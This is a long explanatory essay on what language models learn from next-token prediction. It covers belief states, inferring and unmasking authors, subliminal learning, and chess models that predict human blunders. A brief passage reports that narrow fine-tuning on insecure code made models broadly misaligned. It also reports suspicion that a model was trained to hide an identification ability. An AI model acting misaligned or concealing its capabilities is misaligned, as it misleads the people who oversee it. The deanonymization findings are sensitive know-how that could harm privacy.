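Only part of this has been proved. The results on pseudorandom generators and on order depend on an unproved assumption, also used in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under the same assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data keeps growing with its length, but they can guarantee only logarithmic growth, much slower than natural data appears to show. They say it is likely, but have not proved, that the best predictor's program can exceed the generator's by an unlimited amount when the predictor also gets more time. They also have not proved that Conway's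 Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton known for its moving patterns, meets their definition of emergence.

Epiplexity measures only how much structure there is, and Finzi and colleagues stress that this structure may be irrelevant to a given task. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) adds that epiplexity concerns what a learner could extract in principle, regardless of how the learning happens.

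### Keeping track of where the writer is

Someone who knows exactly how a process works can still not know what stage it has reached. Suppose a program prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. The program needs only three states, but a reader who starts in the middle has to infer its current state from the digits.

| Digits seen so far | What the reader should believe comes next | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
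|---|---|---|
| none | fixed 0, fixed 1 or random digit, equally likely | 50% |
| 1 | fixed 0 (1/3) or random digit (2/3) | 33% |
| 1, 1 | fixed 0, for certain | 0% |
| 0, 1 | random digit, for certain | 50% |
| 1, 0 | fixed 0 or fixed 1, equally likely | 50% |

The middle column lists belief states, which are probability distributions over the hidden states of whatever generates the data. After each token x, the reader updates the belief state by Bayes' rule:

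> new probability of state j ∝ sum over states i of (old probability of i) × (chance that i emits x and moves to j)

This process has three hidden states and seven belief states. A process with hidden states like this is called a hidden Markov model. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that predicting a process generally takes more computational structure than generating it.

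In the last two rows of the table, the next digit is equally uncertain after "0, 1" and after "1, 0", but the digit after next is certain to be 0 only after "0, 1". A model that treated the two cases as the same would lack information it needs one step later. Shai and colleagues therefore expected models to keep such cases apart somewhere in their internal activity.

They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on data from two hidden Markov models. They then fitted linear probes to map the network's internal activity to the correct belief state. The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the reachable points form a fractal. Using the probe, they found a plane in the network's 64-dimensional activity where nearly the same fractal appeared.

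Several checks make it unlikely that the pattern is a coincidence. It emerged gradually during training and became more accurate as the loss fell. A probe fitted on a fifth of the data worked on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fractal collapsed to a point.

The second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched differences in next-token probability much less well (R² = 0.31). The information about belief states was spread across several layers and was lost by the last one, where only the next token matters.

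These systems were tiny, with at most five hidden states and three tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that belief states over natural language would need far more dimensions than a model has, so a language model could only hold a compressed version. They also did not test whether the networks update their belief states by anything like Bayes' rule. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) shows by construction that a transformer could approximate such updating with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with sequence length.

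Later work moved from toy networks to language models. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which extends the theory to agents that act on their surroundings and respond to them, cites a 2025 study by Piotrowski and colleagues, along with Shai and colleagues' study, as an example of using the theory to predict the geometry inside trained networks. The most direct test so far is *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave six open language models, with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of the hidden Markov models for the study, so the language models are unlikely to have seen those in training.

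A probe could read out the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. The models also used this information. Predictions stayed about as good as before when the researchers overwrote the relevant part of the activity with the correct belief state, but became much worse when they wrote in an unrelated one.

The result has two limitations. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could already predict almost optimally, so the figures do not describe hidden processes in general. The models' predictions were also typically only as accurate as those of a simple predictor that looks at the last three to five letters, even though their internal activity held more information than such a predictor uses. The smallest model did worse, and on several processes it was no more accurate than a predictor that looks at one letter.

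*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used text closer to prose than strings of letters. The researchers steered a teacher model so that its writing depended on a hidden variable, which moved among eight states arranged in a ring, and trained a student model on the resulting text. A probe could read the belief state from the student's activity, although the student's version was noisier than that of an ideal observer with access to the teacher. The probe's R² was only about 0.08 higher for the student than for a comparison model that had seen the eight states just as often but had not learned how one leads to the next. Most of what the probe read could therefore have come from recognising the current state without knowing the order of the states.

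### Does a harder task teach more?

Yudkowsky calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being an actual human. Commenters objected more to this comparison than to the idea that models can exceed human ability.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied that human brains also minimise prediction error, on the signals from their senses. Astral Codex Ten describes the same theory, called predictive coding, in which the brain adjusts itself towards whatever would have best predicted the next sensation. Kulveit argues that predicting text and predicting sensory signals are equally open-ended if there is no limit on performance. He gives the example of a friend who analysed data from the particle collider that found the Higgs boson, and so had to model the combined results of a vast number of collisions.

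A later comment in the same thread calls the comparison a type error, because it compares a task with a being. Comparing a human and a model at stated levels of performance gives no ranking either, because GPT-4 predicts web text better than people do but is worse at living a human life.

Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that being human is not enough to solve the model's task. In a later discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he endorsed a commenter's reading of the claim, under which it holds for practically every task, including chess and calculating digits of π. On this reading the claim is true and counters the view that human data imposes a ceiling, but it isn't specific to predicting text.

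Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of models on human feedback, argues that the difficulty of doing a task perfectly doesn't show how capable a model trained on it is. He agrees that GPTs are predictors and expects them to become much smarter than people in the limit. He gives the example of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, encrypted with a standard cipher. Playing perfectly requires breaking the cipher, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a trained player that wins a third of the time, the rate expected by chance, has learned nothing. He also thinks that reaching GPT-4's loss on GPT-4's task is probably much easier than doing as well as a human on the human task.

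Finzi and colleagues effectively tested this. Besides the version with hidden cells, they trained models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of Rule 30, with the whole starting row visible. Nothing in this task is random, so a perfect predictor would have zero loss. The models made no progress, and their estimated epiplexity was close to zero. With Rule 54, the loss kept falling as compute increased, and the models learned a great deal.

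Yudkowsky imagines a mind so good at predicting a particular person that it gives "mongo" a 20% probability of being the next word when that person is making up random words. Kulveit thinks any mind short of a god would use its resources elsewhere, much as a sensible person does not try to predict lottery numbers. What a model learns depends on where its limited compute can lower its error most, and the hardest predictions often take a lot of compute for little improvement.

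Yudkowsky's defenders reply that these objections miss his point. One argues that his post concerns only the direction in which training pushes a model already at roughly human ability. If a better inference would still lower the loss, training favours it, even though perfect prediction is out of reach. Kulveit accepts this much in his original comment, where he agrees that next-token prediction does not imply a cap at human level. The critic in the later exchange accepts it too and disputes only what is inferred from "harder than being a human".

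The weaker claim holds only where partial progress towards an ability lowers the loss, because training works by small adjustments. In a murder mystery, ruling out one suspect already improves the prediction, and in the Markov chain experiment, a rough estimate of a missing row is better than none. But with 300-digit primes or encrypted moves, a half-finished method predicts no better than a blind guess, so training has no partial progress to reinforce. Yudkowsky's clearest examples show that the score can keep improving beyond human ability, but they are therefore among the least likely to affect what a model learns. Sutskever's murder mystery is a better guide to ordinary text.

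Another objection, from a commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, is that nobody has shown that networks of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, can become such good predictors. The reply was that the post rebuts a claim of impossibility and doesn't need to show that any particular ability will appear. That describes the post fairly, but experiments are still needed to show which abilities appear, and those with known generators cover only a few simple ones.

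### From harder inference to finer concepts

Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do, because predicting human text is both different from being a human and harder. A reviewer in the later discussion says the difference should matter more to this conclusion than the difficulty. Kulveit thinks the limits on a model could push it towards either human-like thinking or very unhuman ways of predicting human words. Christiano adds that a model may get much of its ability by copying the reasoning steps people write down.

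A model can get better at inference without using finer concepts. A model that identifies the murderer before the detective does has made a hard inference about a character already in the story. A model that could factor large numbers would have an ability nobody has, but it would still be using the concept of a prime number. The models in the Markov chain experiment learned to estimate rows of the same table that the generator uses.

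More accurate belief states don't necessarily require concepts finer than human ones, since a model can assign better probabilities to categories that people already use. Predicting a writer's mistakes may not require finer concepts either, since a model might do it with the categories a good teacher would use.

Rule 54 is the closest example of new concepts, because its moving patterns appear nowhere in the rule. But anyone who knows the state of every cell can work out which patterns are present, so the patterns are coarser than the generator's own description. People had also named and catalogued such patterns long before anyone trained a network on them. Useful summaries help a model with limited compute, and they help people too, because people's compute is also limited.

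The theory of belief states allows for categories that people lack. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce exactly the same data, and they expect a network to track the states of the smallest one. If people describe the source of a text in other terms, the network's variables could be finer than theirs or cut across them. The experiments so far can't detect this, because in each of them the researchers chose the hidden states and then trained a probe to look for those states.

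## Inferring who wrote the text

In the experiments with known generators, the hidden state belonged to a small program. In human writing, much of what the text leaves out is about the writer, such as their job, their purpose or how trustworthy they are. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky guesses that working out exactly who is talking is noticeably harder than coming up with the next word.

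Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, describe mathematically how a predictor could go about it. They assume that each document has its own hidden context. Their example is a text about meeting friends in a bar. After "ordered a", the words "beer" and "cocktail" are likely, but a predictor that has forgotten the bar might also expect "three course menu". The probability of each possible next token w depends on two scores:

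> P(w) ∝ exp(how well w fits the rules shared by all documents + how well w fits this document's context)

A model can learn the shared rules from its whole training set, but it has to estimate the context from the document it is reading. One method is to find earlier points in the document that resemble the current one and average what followed them, giving the closest matches the most weight. Kong and colleagues prove that a transformer can approximate this estimate, and they also bound the error of transformers trained on such documents. They don't claim that real text follows their formula.

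In this theory, a context is a mathematical function that need not correspond to anything people have a word for. Different divisions between shared rules and context can also give identical predictions. So the theory does not determine whether models sort writers the way people do.

### A worked update

Suppose 20% of writers on the health forum exaggerate, and the other 80% describe their illnesses plainly. Exaggerators say *flu* rather than *cold* 90% of the time, however ill they are. Plain writers say *flu* 40% of the time. Before reading a post, the best estimate of the chance that its writer will say *flu* is

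> 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50

The post begins "worst fever of my life", a phrase found in 30% of exaggerators' posts and 5% of plain writers' posts. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this writer exaggerates is now

> (0.2 × 0.30) / (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.60

and the chance of *flu* becomes

> 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

On posts with this phrase, a predictor that makes the update has an average loss of 0.88 bits on the word, compared with 1 bit for a predictor that stays at 50%.

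The same estimate affects how much weight the predictor should give to what the writer says. Suppose three in eight of the illnesses are severe, whichever kind of writer has them, and plain writers say *flu* for 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. If the writer then says *flu*, a predictor that ignored the opening phrase would put the chance of severe illness at 67.5%. One that took the phrase into account would put it at 48%, and would assign a higher probability to the writer being back at work the next day. Tracking a source's reliability therefore improves predictions even when the only task is to predict the next word. Reliability is also a human concept, which people use whenever they discount a friend's complaints.

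### Age, income and other personal attributes

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of what models infer about writers from ordinary posts. The researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles, labelled them by hand for eight attributes, including age, sex, income and place of birth, and asked nine models to infer these attributes from the comments alone. In one example, a writer complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

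GPT-4's first answer matched 85.5% of the 1,066 labels that the researchers were reasonably sure of. Accuracy ranged from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. Counting a match in any of its top three answers raised overall accuracy to 95.2%. Smaller models did worse. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% and the largest scored 66%.

The human labels in this study serve as both the baseline and the answer key. Unlike the models, the labellers could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases. GPT-4 still recovered many of the 51 labels that people could infer only from the forum's name. But a model gets no credit on a test like this for a distinction that people miss, and it would be marked wrong if it judged a writer more accurately than the labellers did.

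The models were also less accurate on cases that the labellers rated as harder, with a partial exception for cases where people mainly had to look up an obscure fact. In these results, the models inferred human categories nearly as well as people did, at about a hundredth of the cost. When the researchers used commercial software to remove explicit mentions of places, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%, and some of the remaining accuracy came from subtle clues such as regional phrases.

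*Beyond Memorization* relied on models' answers. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) instead used probes to read a chatbot's internal activity and show users what it had inferred about their age, gender and education. Every attribute began as unknown. In a user study, the probes' accuracy rose steadily over the conversation for men but improved little for women, whom they often misclassified by gender and education. The gradual improvement for men fits a model that updates its estimate as it reads. As in the belief-state experiments, the researchers chose what the probes looked for, so the probes could not have revealed an unfamiliar way of sorting users.

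### Recognising individuals

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested a much more specific inference, the writer's name, in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They showed models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Their largest dataset was 15,136 reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The study reports only totals, and only one researcher, who had helped run the conference, handled the reviews.

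Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. Claude Opus 5.5, a slightly older model, did so for 49%, and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%. On new comments by Reddit users, Fable's accuracy was 31%. On the public texts, Fable was correct 87% of the time when it stated a confidence of at least 25%, and only 0.3% of its answers were wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 80%.

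Most of this ability seems to come from remembering particular writers. Desai and colleagues asked each model to rate how familiar it was with a name, without showing it any text. Fable correctly attributed none of the reviews by people it rated as unknown and 76% of those by people it rated as very familiar. It identified the writer of 4% of stories by authors with no profile on Goodreads, a book-rating site, and of every story by an author with more than 10,000 ratings there. No person could have read enough to recognise thousands of reviewers, but that is an advantage in memory.

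Models seem to use the same knowledge to identify a writer and to imitate one. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of 565 Reddit accounts, then asked it who had written them. It named the intended person for 45% of the accounts that it both rated as familiar and recognised from real comments, and for none of the accounts that met neither condition. This suggests that the model stores something about individuals that helps it both identify and predict their writing. However, the same model wrote and judged the imitations, and a human reader might not find them convincing.

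Knowing the author's name in advance helps little in predicting a whole text. If a review is equally likely to come from any of 3,342 people, giving an ideal predictor the name at the start can lower its total loss by at most log₂ 3,342, or 11.7 bits, however long the review is. This is because identifying the author takes only 11.7 bits of information, and without the name the predictor would learn about the author from the review itself. The benefit tends to come early, before the text has revealed the writer's habits. A model can therefore predict a stranger's writing well by picking up those habits as it reads, and a test of whether it can name the author would not measure this ability.

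In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of matching accounts that belong to the same person. They used 987 profiles on LinkedIn, a professional networking site, and about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. Their system found the right account for 45% of the profiles, and 99% of the matches it proposed were correct. An older method, which compared lists of attributes, found the right account for 0.1%. The people in the test had publicly linked their accounts before the researchers removed the links, so they were probably easier to match than people who try to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues write that a skilled investigator would recognise the same signals, and that the models' advantage is cost. If so, re-identification is also a case where models use human distinctions faster than people can.

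### Whether style is a finer variable

People already distinguish individual writers, but they may have no concepts for the features that identify them. A friend can often tell who wrote a message without being able to explain how. A model might track hundreds of small regularities in word choice and rhythm that no reader notices, so style is the best candidate so far for a distinction that people do not draw.

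Such a variable would not necessarily be finer in the sense used here. If it identifies exactly who wrote a text, and the model has stored the facts about that person, the model can derive their age or nationality. But if the variable captures only style, two people of different ages may write alike, and no function of style could then recover their ages. Style would cut across age but still help predict the next word.

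Content accounts for much of models' success at identifying authors, so one has to separate it from style before crediting models with such a variable. Fable named the reviewer for 80% of public reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the others. Desai and colleagues note that in 2003 Hill and Provost had already identified authors 40–45% of the time from citations alone.

Desai and colleagues also tested how often a model could identify an author from topic alone. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each of 34 recent papers and asked it to name two researchers who worked on the problem. It named one of the authors for 12% of the papers, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked for the author, it succeeded for 76%. The full text adds references and technical details as well as style, so the improvement cannot be attributed to style alone.

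As a more direct test, the researchers had Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning. Accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15% on 398 reviews contributed by six researchers, but by only about three points on stories and research papers. Style therefore seems to matter a lot for some kinds of text, though the drop may exaggerate its importance. Models named the author of only 1–4% of public reviews that a detector had labelled as AI-written, so Gemini's own style may have lowered accuracy on the rewritten texts.

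Individual writers have reported similar results. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) reported that Claude reliably named him from two new paragraphs about Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject he had hardly ever written about. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper reported that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 unpublished words about a television series, while ChatGPT and Gemini each guessed a different writer. Piper is a well-known journalist, so Claude had plenty of her writing to learn from.

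The skill doesn't seem to be a general ability to compare styles. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026), a language model kept reporting that pairs of articles differed markedly in style, even when both were formal news. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) found that open models did badly when given only labels for the candidate authors, and did better when given writing samples or descriptions of each author's style.

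When models explain their answers, they cite features that people can understand. Fable correctly attributed a new story to the novelist Joyce Carol Oates, citing sentences with missing subjects, sentences that begin with "For", and menacing speech without quotation marks. A literary critic might give the same reasons. Models can also tell which company's AI wrote a text. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The cues that it and other models cited included curly quotation marks and spaces around dashes, which anyone could learn to look for, though few readers do.

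However, a model's explanation may leave out what produced its answer, so these examples can't rule out that the model used features that have no name. A better test would remove from the text every stylistic feature that people can describe and check whether models still recognise the writer.

Testing base models would also help, because all these results come from finished assistants, and further training can hide an ability as well as add one. The follow-up post *Claude doesn't know who you are* reports that the next version, Opus 4.8, refused far more often and never identified the blogger whom Opus 4.7 had named. Some commenters think Anthropic had trained the model not to reveal an ability it still had from pre-training. Others suspect a change in the training data or a general decline in performance.

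### Traits hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning may be stronger evidence of a distinction that people cannot draw. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, although a human reader would see nothing about cats in the numbers.

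The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting model, which suggests that the student did not infer anything about the author of the numbers. Someone could infer the author's tastes from evidence in the numbers without being a near-copy of the author. If the teacher and student begin with the same weights, a change that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's can also make its other answers more like the teacher's, because the same weights produce both. A model trained on human text is never a near-copy of the writer, so it can't pick up a human trait in this way.

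*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is also fragile. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The add-on's capacity depends on a setting called its rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

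The effect also depended on familiar text in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%. At the rank that produced 50.4%, the figure was 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard "You are Qwen" opening instruction that had accompanied the numbers.

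Cloud and colleagues got stronger and more consistent results with OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Pre-training adjusts all of a model's weights, so an effect that disappears when fine-tuning also adjusts all of them is weak evidence about what pre-training teaches.

### Familiar characters from narrow training

Other fine-tuning experiments have produced changes that people recognise immediately. Nief and colleagues describe 2025 work in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow tasks, such as writing insecure code. The models became misaligned in general, behaving badly on requests unrelated to the code. Turner and colleagues found the same effect across several model families and sizes. In another study by Betley and colleagues, models fine-tuned on outdated 19th-century bird names sometimes behaved as if they were living in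 that century.

The worked update suggests why this could happen. The old bird names might come from 19th-century writers or from modern writers who like old names. If both would write the same list, the list cannot change the odds between them. A model trained on text from ten times as many 19th-century writers would still favour them by ten to one, and would answer questions on other subjects as they would. Fine-tuning is not literally Bayesian updating, but the explanation fits the view of Marks and colleagues that assistants draw on characters learned in pre-training.

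These results favour the anchoring view, because the models generalised from narrow data to kinds of character that people already know. But the evidence is somewhat one-sided, because researchers can easily spot answers that are malicious or more than a century out of date. If fine-tuning had moved a model towards a kind of writer that has no name, researchers could easily have mistaken the change for noise.

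## Predicting the mistakes people make

A model that has worked out what kind of person is writing still has to predict that person's mistakes. People misspell words, misremember dates and slip up in arithmetic, and log loss rewards the model for giving high probability to the mistake the writer made, not to the correct version. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argues that predicting a mistake can take more ability than making it. Someone who can guess another person's errors can act them out without being equally error-prone, like the actress who studied drunks without getting drunk. Yudkowsky compares this with predicting how a flint handaxe will chip, which people do without behaving like flint.

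On this argument, the predictor has to represent the person's situation, the limits of what they know or notice, and how the two combine to produce an error. But a model might also learn an error as a habit, without representing the right answer. Suppose pupils post their homework online, and many of them work out 1/2 + 1/3 by adding the tops and the bottoms, which gives 2/5. A model can predict 2/5 by applying the same wrong rule, even if it doesn't represent the correct answer, 5/6.

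A model trained on text from pupils of mixed ability needs a way to arrive at both right and wrong answers. If 60% of pupils write 5/6 for 1/2 + 1/3 and 40% write 2/5, the best predictor gives those answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. Earlier sums on the page then help it predict which answer a particular pupil will give. Once those sums show that the pupil adds the tops and bottoms separately, though, the model could compute 2/5 and ignore the correct method. To test whether it still works out the right answer when predicting a pupil who will get the sum wrong, an experiment has to check whether that answer is available inside the model.

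### Measuring skill and error in chess

Chess suits this kind of experiment because both skill and error can be measured. Players have ratings, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. Researchers can judge each move with a chess program far stronger than any human. They usually call a move a blunder if it cuts the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The website Lichess has published records of billions of games between players of all levels.

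The best move is a poor guide to what people play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, on positions from human games. It chose the same move as the human 33–41% of the time. Weakening it by limiting how far it looked ahead did not make it match human moves more often. Even for fairly weak players, the strongest version predicted moves best, although it played far better than they did.

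The researchers then trained nine networks, called Maia, to predict human moves. Each learned from 12 million games between players in one narrow rating band. The Maia networks matched 46–52% of moves, and each did best on players near its own band. They were also better at predicting blunders than Leela, a strong program that learned by playing against itself. When the researchers let Maia look ahead before choosing a move, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. A network can therefore predict human moves well without searching through possible continuations for the best move, and searching can make its predictions worse. These results don't establish how much information about the best move the network has without searching.

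### Inferring skill from a game record

Maia's designers sorted the games by rating before training. A model that reads ordinary text has to infer a writer's limits. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) tested whether next-token prediction leads a model to do this. He trained two small transformers on the moves of 16 million Lichess games, written as text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with each character as a token. He did not give the models the rules of chess or the players' ratings.

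A probe on the larger model's activity distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe on an untrained network reached 69.3%, so some of the evidence is easy to pick up from the moves themselves, but training made skill much easier to detect. The wide gap between the two groups also made them easier to distinguish. When Karvonen tried to estimate exact ratings instead, the average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for an untrained network. Other probes identified the contents of 99.6% of the squares on the board, much as earlier researchers had done with models of Othello. The model therefore represents both the board and something about the player's skill.

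Karvonen also tested whether the model uses its estimate of skill. He averaged the model's activity over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the model's activity while it played the weakest setting of Stockfish. The effect depended on how the games began:

| Start of the game | Score without the change | Score with skill added | Score with skill subtracted |
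|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The score counts a draw as half a win. After a random start, adding skill raised the score to 2.6 times its original level. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like beginners' moves, so the model predicts that the players will keep playing like beginners. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random starts as low-skill.

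This supports the actress argument, since the model could play better than the players it seemed to be predicting. The much smaller gain from a normal start suggests the model had little unused ability there. The average player in its training data had a rating of about 1690, which Karvonen puts above the model's own level. Adding skill could recover ability the model already had, but it couldn't make the model a master. Karvonen also reported results from the best of several settings he tried, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

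### What the model still represents when it predicts a blunder

The higher score shows that the model could play better, but not what it represented when it predicted a bad move. A later version of Maia makes this easier to study, because researchers can change the player's rating and keep everything else the same. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the nine networks with one that takes the position and both players' ratings as input. It predicts human moves better than the best of the nine, with a perplexity of 4.07 against 4.67, and its advantage is larger on blunders than on good moves. Changing the rating of the player to move changes the predicted move up to 22% of the time.

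In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used this network to test whether a low rating removes knowledge or changes how the network uses it. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move from some higher rating onward. They then trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is threatened or whether the king is safe.

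The threats that weak players overlook were no harder to find in the network's activity at low ratings than at high ones, although they might have been if the network predicted blunders out of habit. Average probe accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical concept it varied by only about half a percentage point across the 11 rating settings. Probes trained at one setting also worked at the others, with modest losses in accuracy. In 93.6% of the positions, the high-rated prediction dealt with at least one of these concepts that the low-rated prediction failed to deal with.

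The design of Maia-2 makes part of this result less surprising. The network processes the board before the rating comes in, so its early description of the position is the same for every player. A concept could disappear only if the later layers discarded information. Tang and colleagues found that these layers do discard some. After the rating came in, their probes recovered Stockfish's overall score for the position less accurately at low ratings than at high ones, but recovered simple facts, such as whether the player could capture the opponent's queen, equally well at both. The 172 concepts are also yes-or-no features, unlike the overall score, which is a graded judgement of the whole board. A low rating may therefore make the network's assessment of who is winning less precise without removing its information about threats.

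A second experiment tested whether the retained information was enough to find the right move. Jiao and colleagues retrained only Maia-2's output layer, which turns 1,024 numbers describing the position into probabilities for moves. They trained a separate layer for each of 71 concepts, using the best move as the target. In the lowest rating band, accuracy on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The output layer can only reweight and add up the numbers it receives, so those numbers must already have contained most of the information needed to choose the best move.

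To check whether the new layers had succeeded by learning some peculiarity of the low-rating activity, the researchers trained them only on activity from the highest rating setting. Accuracy in the lowest band still reached 80.0%. The layers had not simply become better at chess in general, either. When the researchers applied a layer trained for one concept to positions involving others, it did worse on average than the original layer in every band except the lowest.

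A less invasive test left all the weights unchanged. The researchers amplified features in the network's activity associated with the relevant concept. This raised accuracy in the lowest band to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified randomly chosen features. So the low rating works partly by weakening the influence of threats that the network has already detected.

These results favour the actress over the habit, but with two important limits. As in the belief-state experiments, the probes looked only for concepts that people already had. The researchers also trained the new output layer on best moves, so the result shows only that the right move can be worked out from the network's activity, not that the network had worked it out.

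The choice of positions also matters, because Jiao and colleagues kept only those where Maia-2 finds the best move at high ratings. This guaranteed that the network had the relevant ability somewhere. Maia-2 was also trained to predict which moves were legal and who would win, so some of its knowledge could come from those tasks rather than from predicting human moves. Karvonen's model was trained only on the text of the games, so the two studies together make a better case than either alone.

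### How averaging removes errors

So far, the better ability has come from changing a model's internal activity or weights. A model can also outperform the people it learned from without these changes, if those people make different enough mistakes from one another.

Suppose a position has one good move and six bad ones, and many players each choose the good move 40% of the time and each bad move 10% of the time. A model that predicts these players perfectly gives the good move a probability of 40%. It plays exactly as well as they do if it picks moves with those probabilities, but it finds the good move every time if it always picks the most likely one.

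People control this with a setting called temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Low temperatures favour the most likely option, which amounts to taking a vote among the players.

Now suppose the players share a misconception. They still find the good move 40% of the time, but one tempting bad move attracts them 50% of the time and another bad move 10%. Here a vote makes things worse:

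| Temperature | Chance of the good move if errors are scattered | Chance of the good move if errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as the players choose) | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 29% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

If the players' errors are spread over different moves in four positions out of five and fall on the same move in the fifth, a model that always picks the most likely move will be right 80% of the time, twice as often as any of the players. It would still make every mistake that most of them make.

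Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved in *Transcendence* (2024) that a model needs a low temperature to outperform the best expert it learned from, in a simplified setting where every expert is equally likely to have supplied each answer. At a temperature of 1, a perfect predictor's average performance equals the average of the experts' performances, which can't exceed the best expert's. They then trained three transformers on chess games, capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. With the temperature near zero, the 1000 and 1300 models played at around 1500, well above any player in their training data.

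Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. That fits how weak players lose. They play reasonably for a while and then make a serious mistake, and different players make it in different places.

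The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' errors were less varied. The moves of players rated up to 1500 were more alike than those of players rated up to 1000, which fits this explanation, though the researchers could only compare positions that came up many times. The strength of the training data also matters. *CHSM8* (2026) reports on a later chess transformer, also trained only to predict, that beat the 1500 model by 163 games to 7, with 30 draws. The paper describes a large gap as expected, because the older model had seen only players rated 1500 or less.

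Averaging is poor evidence for the actress argument, however, because it doesn't require the model to represent the right answer. In the voting example, a table of how often people chose each move would be enough. Real chess games soon reach unique positions, so a model has to generalise from similar ones, but it could still be predicting which moves are popular rather than which are good.

The training score also doesn't reward the better play. In the scattered case, the true probabilities give a log loss of 2.52 bits per move. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 gives better moves but a worse loss of 2.86 bits, because people make the bad moves 60% of the time. Pre-training rewards predicting these errors accurately, and whoever sets the temperature decides to leave them out.

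### Combining what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes averaging from two other ways a model can outperform its sources. The paper tests all three with invented facts about fictional people and places, so the models could not have seen the answers before. In the averaging test, 100 simulated experts each believed a different mixture of true and false statements, with only 20% of the facts correct. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero.

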